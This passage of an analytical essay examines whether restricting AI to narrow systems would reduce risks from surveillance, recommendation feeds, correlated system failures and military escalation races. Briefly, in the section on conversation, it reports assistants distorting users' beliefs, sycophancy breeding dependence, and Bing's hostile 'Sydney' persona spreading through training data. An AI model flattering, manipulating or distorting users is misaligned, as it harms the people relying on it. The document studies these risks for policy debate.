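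It is harder to find out whether the technology works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that favours unrest has less effect in places that have already bought more of the technology. In their main estimate:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police face recognition

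All quantities are in standard deviations from the average. The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and 0.69, about a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation higher. The same increase cut the effect by more than half when face recognition and high-resolution cameras were measured together, but cameras alone made no difference.

Several checks support a causal reading. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, reduced the effect of the weather by only a fifth as much, a reduction statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier unrest did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather, and controlling for police hiring barely changed the result.

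The estimate is still less certain than its headline suggests. The weather is random, but police forces' stock of face recognition isn't, so some unmeasured difference between forces could explain part of the result. In the simplest version of the analysis, the key figure narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 per cent level, though it is significant when the analysis allows for population. The estimate also describes how places respond to a shock, not their total unrest. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI.

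They also found that a year after a police force bought the technology, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of its new recruits had desk jobs. Patrol officers are the people most likely to face a crowd and decide whether to obey orders, so even this very narrow system seems to have reduced the state's need for them, and so their leverage. Within two years of a first contract from a police force in a place with recent unrest, firms had released about ten more software products, an increase of almost 49 per cent, including products for commercial customers. Repression therefore helped pay for better technology, and a policy of allowing only narrow systems would leave this cycle intact.

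Later work with different data supports the same conclusion. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with 136,330 protests in China. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and there were signs that some protests shifted to the next few streets. The paper's explanation is that people who see a camera may behave more carefully near it, but face recognition allows the police to find the organisers before a protest grows.

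Yet protest in China continues. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 incidents that year, 44 per cent more than in 2024, with a new peak in protests over unpaid wages. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) see a clear gap between the technology's promise and its results. They point to the "white paper" protests of 2022, which criticised the national leadership directly despite heavy surveillance and censorship. The rise in protests is compatible with face recognition suppressing some of them, since a weak economy could have produced still more without it.

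Counts of protests in China are also becoming less reliable. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. It attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February, and estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half. Beraja and colleagues argued that censors generally left local unrest alone during the years they studied, but anyone repeating their study with data from 2026 could no longer assume that.

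China also had a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations long before it had face recognition. Carrozza and colleagues therefore think the technology may make more difference in countries without such a network, where governments can now buy much of the equipment ready-made. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. These imports are associated with less fair and less credible elections, but in an article on interest.co.nz the team attributes both to governments' wish for more control. They found no such link in mature democracies.

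### Recommendation feeds and conversation

Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas, songs and customs need someone to make them, enjoy them and pass them on. A recommendation algorithm takes over only part of this process by deciding the order in which people see posts or videos. It is narrow because it predicts what will hold a user's attention but cannot write a post.

Experiments on major platforms have found modest effects on politics. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes barely changed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) re-ranked posts on X for ten days during the 2024 campaign to change how much partisan hostility people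 saw. This shifted people's feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a seven-week experiment by Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), turning on X's algorithm moved some opinions to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. Users had followed new accounts while the algorithm was on and kept seeing their posts afterward.

These experiments probably miss some of the influence that feeds have. They change what a few thousand people see while everyone else's feed stays the same, so they cannot measure how politicians and journalists adapt to an algorithm that ranks everybody's posts.

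Conversational models can influence people in many more ways, because they can answer an objection, draft a message or advise on a divorce. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but these were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they became more frequent over time. Users also rated such conversations more highly. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering assistant became less willing to make up, yet trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. If 500 million people each had one conversation a day, a rate of one severe case in two thousand would still mean 250,000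 a day.

Emotional dependence may not require conversation. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak but offered touch and warmth. The robots also comforted the children during separation from their mothers. Such a companion robot could be legal under the strict version.

General models let ideas spread without people, while feeds and simple robots do not. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues report that users posted the exchanges online, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character could survive without people valuing or even remembering it.

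When the only AI involved is a recommendation algorithm, ideas still need people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their followers lose the people who spread them. Even so, platforms can test variations quickly enough to find and exploit human weaknesses before anyone learns to resist them. General models could remove the need for people to spread ideas, so cultural leverage depends more on single-system generality than political leverage does. The strict version would therefore protect much of people's cultural leverage, but the loose version would not, because it permits the passive assistants that people already consult.

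### Would people resist?

These arguments assume that people won't resist, which Jedlička doubts. His examples of resistance include workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also draws on reactance theory, which predicts that people who feel they are losing a freedom will try to restore it. AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were.

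Jedlička expects this resistance to vary between countries. The European Union may soften the shock with its labour protections, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and public discussion of it. He also imagines two opposing blocs within a country, one of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and the other of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

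His argument makes a smooth and uniform decline less likely, but it does not show who would win a revolt. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly expects AI-equipped security forces to stop unrest before it can pressure the state.

If AI stays narrow, people should in some ways be better able to resist governments and firms. More of them would still do work that these institutions could not replace, so they could strike. Officials would have to connect one system's output to another's, and some might leak plans or refuse to help. Under the strict version of narrowness, a government also couldn't assign a persuasive assistant to every citizen.

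But surveillance targets this ability to organise. In a standard model of protest, associated with the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person joins once the number of others protesting reaches that person's threshold. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person protests alone, the second joins because one person is already there, and so on until all 100 are protesting. A single face-recognition match could let the police identify and detain the person with a threshold of 1. Nobody would then join the first protester, although the other 98 people would be nearly as discontented as before.

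The same model suggests why surveillance sometimes fails. If there are two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, detaining any one person still leaves a protest of 99. When grievances are widespread, there are too many potential organisers to remove. This fits the Chinese evidence fairly well. About 85 per cent of the incidents the China Dissent Monitor has recorded since 2022 concern economic grievances, according to Tibetan Review's *Far more protests taking place in China than reported* (2026), and openly political protests are much rarer. Unlike opponents of a government, unpaid workers at a building site don't have to find each other before they protest, because they already know each other and share a complaint.

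People could therefore keep the power to protest about wages or land while losing the power to change who governs them. A government may even find local protests useful, because they reveal which officials are causing trouble. A later government that wanted to restore political freedom would inherit the surveillance equipment. Carrozza and colleagues warn that a face-recognition network is difficult to remove once it is connected to a national identity database, whoever is in power.

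## Do many narrow systems fail together?

Narrow systems can fail together when they share a component or data. For example, face-recognition cameras, banks and benefits offices can all rely on one national identity database, so an error in it could stop all of them. Systems that different people built separately may also follow similar strategies, so that one unusual event makes them all fail. Or systems may react to each other, so that one system's output causes the next to make a mistake. A ban on general AI would therefore reduce these correlated failures only if it removed some of the connections and similarities between systems.

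### How much a shared cause matters

The nuclear industry began to model shared causes in the 1970s, because a backup pump is little use if the same fault stops both pumps. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which is perhaps still the most common approach. It divides each system's failures into two parts:

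failure rate = (1 − β) × failure rate + β × failure rate

Each system's failures are either its own or come from causes that all the systems share, and β is the fraction that come from shared causes. If each of n systems fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail together is about βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. The table assumes that each system fails 1 per cent of the time.

| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 1% | All fail, if β is 10% |
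|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

If ten systems fail independently, a joint failure is so unlikely that nobody needs to plan for it. If a tenth of failures have a common cause, a joint failure happens about once in a thousand trials, and using ten systems instead of three makes it almost no less likely.

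A tenth is at the upper end of what engineers assume for industrial equipment. The checklist in IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, gives values of β from 0.5 to 5 per cent for control logic and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. An older checklist ranges from 0.1 to 30 per cent, depending on how similar the equipment is, how well its owners keep the units apart, and how they train staff. There is no comparable table for AI systems. The model also assumes that a common cause stops every system, so it overstates the danger when the cause affects only some of them. It leaves out failures that spread from one system to the next.

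### Three failures without general AI

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines by hand. Ten days later, the company reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online. The fault was in ordinary code, not AI, and that code did only one job, but a very large number of organisations ran it.

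The quantitative hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 had no such component in common. They used computers to rank shares by measures such as a company's book value relative to its share price, then bought the top-ranked shares and bet against the bottom-ranked ones. Their methods were similar, so their holdings were too. In the week of 6 August, several of them suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo suggest in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) that a large fund or trading desk had to sell quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral. On their account, its trades moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then had to sell as well.

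This account is a hypothesis, since outsiders could not see the funds' trades. Khandani and Lo tested it by simulating typical strategies, one of which lost almost 7 per cent in three days and regained nearly 6 per cent on the fourth. Funds that traded with borrowed money could lose several times as much. In a later paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) identified a brief wave of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. They also concluded that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing money on 8 August, when the funds most needed someone to trade with. Prices recovered quickly, but a fund that had sold at the bottom could not benefit.

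In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to each other within minutes. US markets were already falling because of Greece's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton 2010). The program was designed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

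Under that rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell more. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast trading programs then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, although no new buyers had arrived. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the main share indices fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading halted the fall in that market. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at one stage and closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

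People still disagree about the cause. The press identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day (CNNMoney, 2010). Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators that produced the report, thought there was "no one culprit". In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders in the same market, and he later pleaded guilty. If several of these explanations are partly right, more care by any one firm might not have prevented the crash.

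### When everyone uses the same algorithm

The hedge funds bore the losses from their own similarity, but in hiring or lending the harm may fall on other people. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave the first formal account of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

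Suppose two employers each have a recruiter who recognises a good applicant 75 per cent of the time, and an algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. Each employer makes fewer mistakes with the algorithm. But if the recruiters' mistakes are independent, both reject the same good applicant only 6.25 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25). If both employers use the algorithm, that figure rises to 20 per cent.

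Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) call this effect outcome homogenisation. They compare how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. For the two employers with a shared algorithm, independent failures would coincide 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and the observed rate of 20 per cent is five times that. They also propose that systems built from the same data or the same base model homogenise outcomes more, even if their owners adapt them for different purposes.

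Peng and Garg argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because firms hire about as many people in total and an applicant whom the algorithm rates highly can choose between several offers. Applicants it rates poorly do much worse, though, since applying elsewhere doesn't help them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with real CVs and job descriptions. In their simulation, each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Part of that gap is harmless, because any competent recruiter would reject applicants who are unsuited to the job. But using a different model from its competitors evidently does not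 make a firm's decisions independent of theirs.

### How similar are the errors of different models?

Kim and colleagues also compared the wrong answers of language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On a harder set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, the mistakes they still make therefore overlap more.

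Some of this agreement may arise only because some questions are hard, and even unrelated models tend to get hard questions wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kinds of data, allowing for each question's difficulty, and most of the excess agreement disappeared or even reversed. However, analysts have to infer difficulty from how many models get a question wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard and the blind spot won't show up in the results. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

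Later work suggests that models still agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict after a correction of this kind. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in pairs on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their texts together, which saves more space when the texts share patterns. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. Diversity seems to reduce shared errors, but even the pairs that wrote least alike did not fail independently on average.

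How often pairs of systems fail together can also be a misleading guide to how often the whole group will. Suppose three systems each fail half the time. A and B are independent, and C fails exactly when A and B both fail or both succeed. Any two of the three are then independent, yet all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three fully independent systems would. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar effect among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the mathematics problems, whereas their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure comes from only 17 problems, so a few errors in the answer key would change it considerably.

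These overlaps weaken the safeguard of asking several models and accepting the majority's answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, so their mistakes did not cancel out.

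Models also resemble each other when there is no right answer. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models made much more uniform choices in games than people did, even when they gained nothing by agreeing. If trading or purchasing agents behaved the same way, they could cause a repeat of August 2007 even if no fund copied another. But similarity in one respect need not extend to others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI can standardise the conventions programmers follow while their approaches to a problem stay varied. Even so, in competitions with more uniform entries, scores collectively fell further when judges moved from public to hidden data.

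So far there is less evidence that models pass their errors on to people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had three older models forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation is partly due to the method, because the same events surprise every forecaster. For example, two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Human forecasts on the website Metaculus did not move detectably towards the models' mistakes after ChatGPT appeared. But Metaculus attracts unusually skilled forecasters, and the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

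### Would the ban make failures more independent?

General models probably make failures in different domains more correlated. If a hospital, a court and a freight company all build on the same base model, one flaw can affect all three, and a bad update can reach them on the same day. The strict version of a narrow-only regime would remove this connection, since a mistake in a program that reads X-rays has no obvious way to spread to a program that plans freight routes.

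Within a domain, however, narrow systems can be just as alike. Jo and colleagues trained 57 small models on the same data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. When Jo and colleagues compared the forests only with each other, the forests' mistakes looked independent, because the analysis attributed every shared mistake to the difficulty of the case. When they added other types of model to the comparison, they found that the forests had many mistakes in common. So narrow systems can show the same monoculture as language models when developers use the same data and method.

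Developers could avoid some of these shared failures with little loss of accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many prediction tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A regulator could require banks to use different models. Without such a rule, the cost of building and licensing narrow systems may lead banks to use the same ones. If a credit-scoring system is expensive to license, a country may end up with two suppliers, and every bank will buy from one of them.

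Narrow systems could also fail together because they share infrastructure, which the ban would not change. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned that AI makes financial firms depend on a few suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models. It also warned that widespread use of similar models and data could lead firms to trade in the same direction. The strict version of the ban would mostly solve the problem of shared pre-trained models, but narrow systems would still run on the same chips and cloud services, and trading programs might still learn from the same price data.

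The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of the retained fraction. Suppose that while general models are legal, 10 per cent of failures have a common cause, with 6 points from a shared base model and 4 from cloud services, chips and other suppliers. The strict version of the ban would remove the 6 points. The chance that ten systems fail together would fall from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500, a retained fraction of 40 per cent. If the base model accounted for only 2 of the 10 points, the retained fraction would be 80 per cent. Nobody has measured the real split. These figures also depend on narrow systems failing as often as general ones. If each failed twice as often, the retained fraction would double. In the second case it would reach 160 per cent, so the ban would make joint failures more common.

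Many narrow systems could fail together after a shock that none of them has seen before. When a pandemic begins, demand forecasts based on earlier years go wrong everywhere at once, even if the software comes from different suppliers. A narrow forecasting system cannot read the news and infer that people will soon change what they buy. A general system might, but if every firm used the same one, they would all share its mistakes.

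The ban would have mixed effects on systems that react to each other. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts react to each other quickly, small failures will sometimes combine into disasters even when every part works as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* applies his theory to AI. Under the strict version, people have to connect systems from different domains, which adds delay and gives someone a chance to notice a mistaken order for 40,000 chair legs. But the strict version permits fast reactions within a domain, which were enough to cause the Flash Crash. It also permits fixed links between systems, so a false reading in one firm's stock system could still trigger orders from several suppliers.

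The loose version would prevent much less. It allows passive general models and supervised composites, so most industries could keep relying on a few base models. Supervisors might catch some errors, but if they consulted an assistant built on the same model, it might well repeat the mistake.

### From an outage to permanent collapse

None of the three events came close to an existential catastrophe, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that many smaller failures could add up to one. Under her accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This differs from the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster.

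Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe, governments watch their citizens closely, and attackers can break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

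Kasirzadeh adds in a footnote that her argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable capabilities in particular domains. This is plausible for much of her scenario. Narrow systems can watch crowds and attack household devices, and job losses depend on how much work AI systems cover. Personalised propaganda relies more on general language models, so a strict ban on general systems might leave people better able to agree on what had happened, making recovery easier.

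The argument is weakest at the step from a severe outage to a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but it doesn't show that the damage would last, since world output was above its 2019 level again by 2021. Interconnection also helps with repair, because a region that still has electricity can send transformers and engineers to one that has none. It would help much less if every region failed at the same time, so whether failures are correlated matters to her argument.

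Whether damage accumulates depends on how quickly people repair it. Suppose a failure each year destroys 10% of an economy's original capacity, and people repair a fixed share of all outstanding damage before the next failure. If they repair half, the damage settles at 10% just before each failure and 20% just after it. If they repair only a tenth, the same failures push the damage towards 90% before each failure and 100% after it, which would leave none of the original capacity.

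In the three real events, repair took between a few minutes and a few weeks, so little damage was left to accumulate. People also learned from them. After the Flash Crash, for example, US regulators introduced automatic limits on how far a share's price can move within minutes. Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out such responses. Kasirzadeh also does not say at what point the damage would become irreversible, although she calls for monitoring and simulations that might help to find out.

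Automation could slow repair, however, even if every system stayed narrow. After the CrowdStrike failure, technicians restarted computers by hand, and some airline staff wrote out boarding passes. This requires people who can do the work without the system. If a narrow system has planned all of a country's freight for 20 years, few people may remember how to plan it. The strict version gives some protection, because the people who normally connect the systems would already understand how they fit together when one failed.

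Slow repair alone would not make a collapse permanent, because people could rebuild once failures became less frequent. Something else would have to prevent them from rebuilding. For example, a false alarm in a nuclear warning system might start a war before anyone could correct it, or a government might take emergency powers during a long blackout and use its surveillance equipment to keep them.

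## Could races over narrow military systems lead to catastrophic escalation?

War could make a repairable failure permanent, and states are already competing over military AI. Armed forces are racing to deploy systems that find targets, guide weapons and advise commanders, while states and companies are racing to build general AI. A narrow-only regime forbids the race to general AI but leaves most of the military race legal.

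A ban on general AI might even speed up military deployment. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, competition over AI is an integral part of the wider rivalry between the United States and China. If both countries gave up general AI, they would still be rivals and would still have the chips and engineers, which they could redirect to tracking submarines or attacking computer networks. How much this would achieve is uncertain, because such projects also depend on sensors, ships and missiles, which take years to build.

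### A model of the race to be first

The ban would end the race to general AI only if states obeyed it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can get ahead by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

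A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

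*s* = µ/(*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
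|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, because skimping on safety then gains a team less ground. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which is the least intuitive result.

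The model suggests that a ban might not help much if some teams evade it. Five teams that compete openly with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1 have a 67 per cent chance of disaster. A ban might stop three of them while the other two carry on in secret, each knowing only its own capability. If breaking the agreement has raised those two teams' enmity to 1, the chance of disaster is still 67 per cent.

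Some of the model's assumptions hold only if the race ends when one team wins and the other teams gain nothing. Armstrong and colleagues justify this by assuming that the first AI will be extremely powerful, which fits general AI better than most narrow systems. For example, the second army to get good logistics software still benefits from it. In the model, if two teams know each other's capabilities and µ is 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to about 10 per cent.

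But a few narrow systems could offer a similar prize. A state that could locate all of its rival's nuclear weapons might be able to disarm the rival, so the rival would regard losing that race as close to a disaster. In one respect, the model also understates the danger of a race to deploy narrow systems, because it includes only the winner's precautions. A fault in the slower country's missile-warning system could start a war just as easily.

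### Fighting faster than commanders can follow

The defence analyst Paul Scharre uses "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or escalate before people can intervene, by analogy with flash crashes in financial markets. Suppose two rival fleets patrol the same strait with automated defences. One ship's system mistakes a stray drone for an attack and fires. The other side's system fires back, and the first system treats this as confirmation of an attack. If each reply takes two seconds and the admirals need five minutes to find out what is happening and order a halt, the systems could fire 150 times before the order is given. Nobody has the authority to pause both fleets the way a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone.

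Each system in this example has one job and might not use AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, and that some do so without AI. Both versions of the regime would allow the two fleets' defences. The strict version might slow an exchange that crossed domains, since a person would have to pass results from a satellite-imagery system to a missile-planning system. But it permits fixed links between systems, and a regulator could easily accept "air defence" as one domain.

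Commanders who add a human check risk losing to an enemy who doesn't, so they face the same choice as the two chair makers in the delegation game.

A battle between automated ships would be a disaster for the crews, but it would have to spread much further to threaten civilisation. In a paper for SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish three kinds of escalation. Escalation can be deliberate. It can also be inadvertent, when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, or accidental, when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. A flash war could begin by accident and then escalate inadvertently as each side hit something the other considered vital.

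Nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment, which makes this more likely. For example, the same US satellites detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If a narrow program disabled a satellite to help win a conventional battle, the other government might see it as preparation for a nuclear strike. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University raised a similar worry about computer networks ahead of a US-China summit in September 2026, warning that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

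No flash war is known to have happened. Political leaders would have strong reasons to stop one, and would usually have time to do so before anyone used a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, an article in The News on SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, reports that states are believed to use AI in nuclear command only for support work such as maintenance and monitoring. The greatest danger is therefore that a fast conventional battle leaves frightened leaders with only minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

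### Finding the weapons meant for retaliation

Leaders would feel more pressure to act quickly if they feared losing their nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second strike. Accurate missiles have long been able to destroy fixed silos, so the United States, Russia and China also put nuclear weapons on submarines or mobile launchers, which an attacker has to find.

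RAND held three workshops on this subject in 2017 with AI researchers and nuclear experts. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that participants thought AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability by 2040 but disagreed about how.

Their main example is the mobile missile launcher. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the warhead is in flight. In an earlier RAND model with a ten-minute flight, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher, and so 300 or 500 to cover a hundred. Cruise missiles fired from nearby would reduce the number to one or two per launcher, and from very close range even conventional weapons might be enough. AI can help find and follow the launchers, but the attacker still needs sensors that can detect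 them and weapons based near them.

The attacker also needs near-perfect results, because a cautious government would not start a nuclear war if even one enemy launcher were likely to survive. Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others. At least one launcher would survive 63 per cent of the time. If the chance were 90 per cent, an average of ten would survive.

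But the threatened government does not know how good the attacker's software is. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that already works. A government that fears losing its launchers may build more weapons, plan to fire them as soon as it detects an attack, or strike first in a crisis. Russia has invested in large silo-based missiles that it would probably have to launch under attack, and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would find its own way past US defences. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system that would pass launch authority to field commanders if an attack cut off the political leadership.

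None of these steps depends on general AI. Software that recognises a launcher in a radar image or a submarine in a sonar recording is narrow, although it may combine data from many sensors. Earlier software was even narrower. In the late 1980s, a US research project tried to use rule-based programs to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers. Both versions of the regime would permit far better trackers, so a ban would do almost nothing to block this route to escalation.

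It is less clear how close any state is to building such a tracker. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that autonomy in conventional weapons capable of hitting nuclear forces may threaten a state's ability to launch a second strike. But in March 2026, two former US officials on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* still discussed AI that could make the oceans "transparent" as a future capability. Some participants at RAND's workshops expected states to protect their launchers by feeding false patterns to the enemy's software. That could restore confidence in a second strike, but a government cannot easily test whether the deception works on the enemy's real system.

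### False alarms and better warning

A country that plans to launch its missiles before an enemy can destroy them has to trust its warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported an American attack that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles than the handful on the screen. The system could not make that judgment because it could only detect launches.

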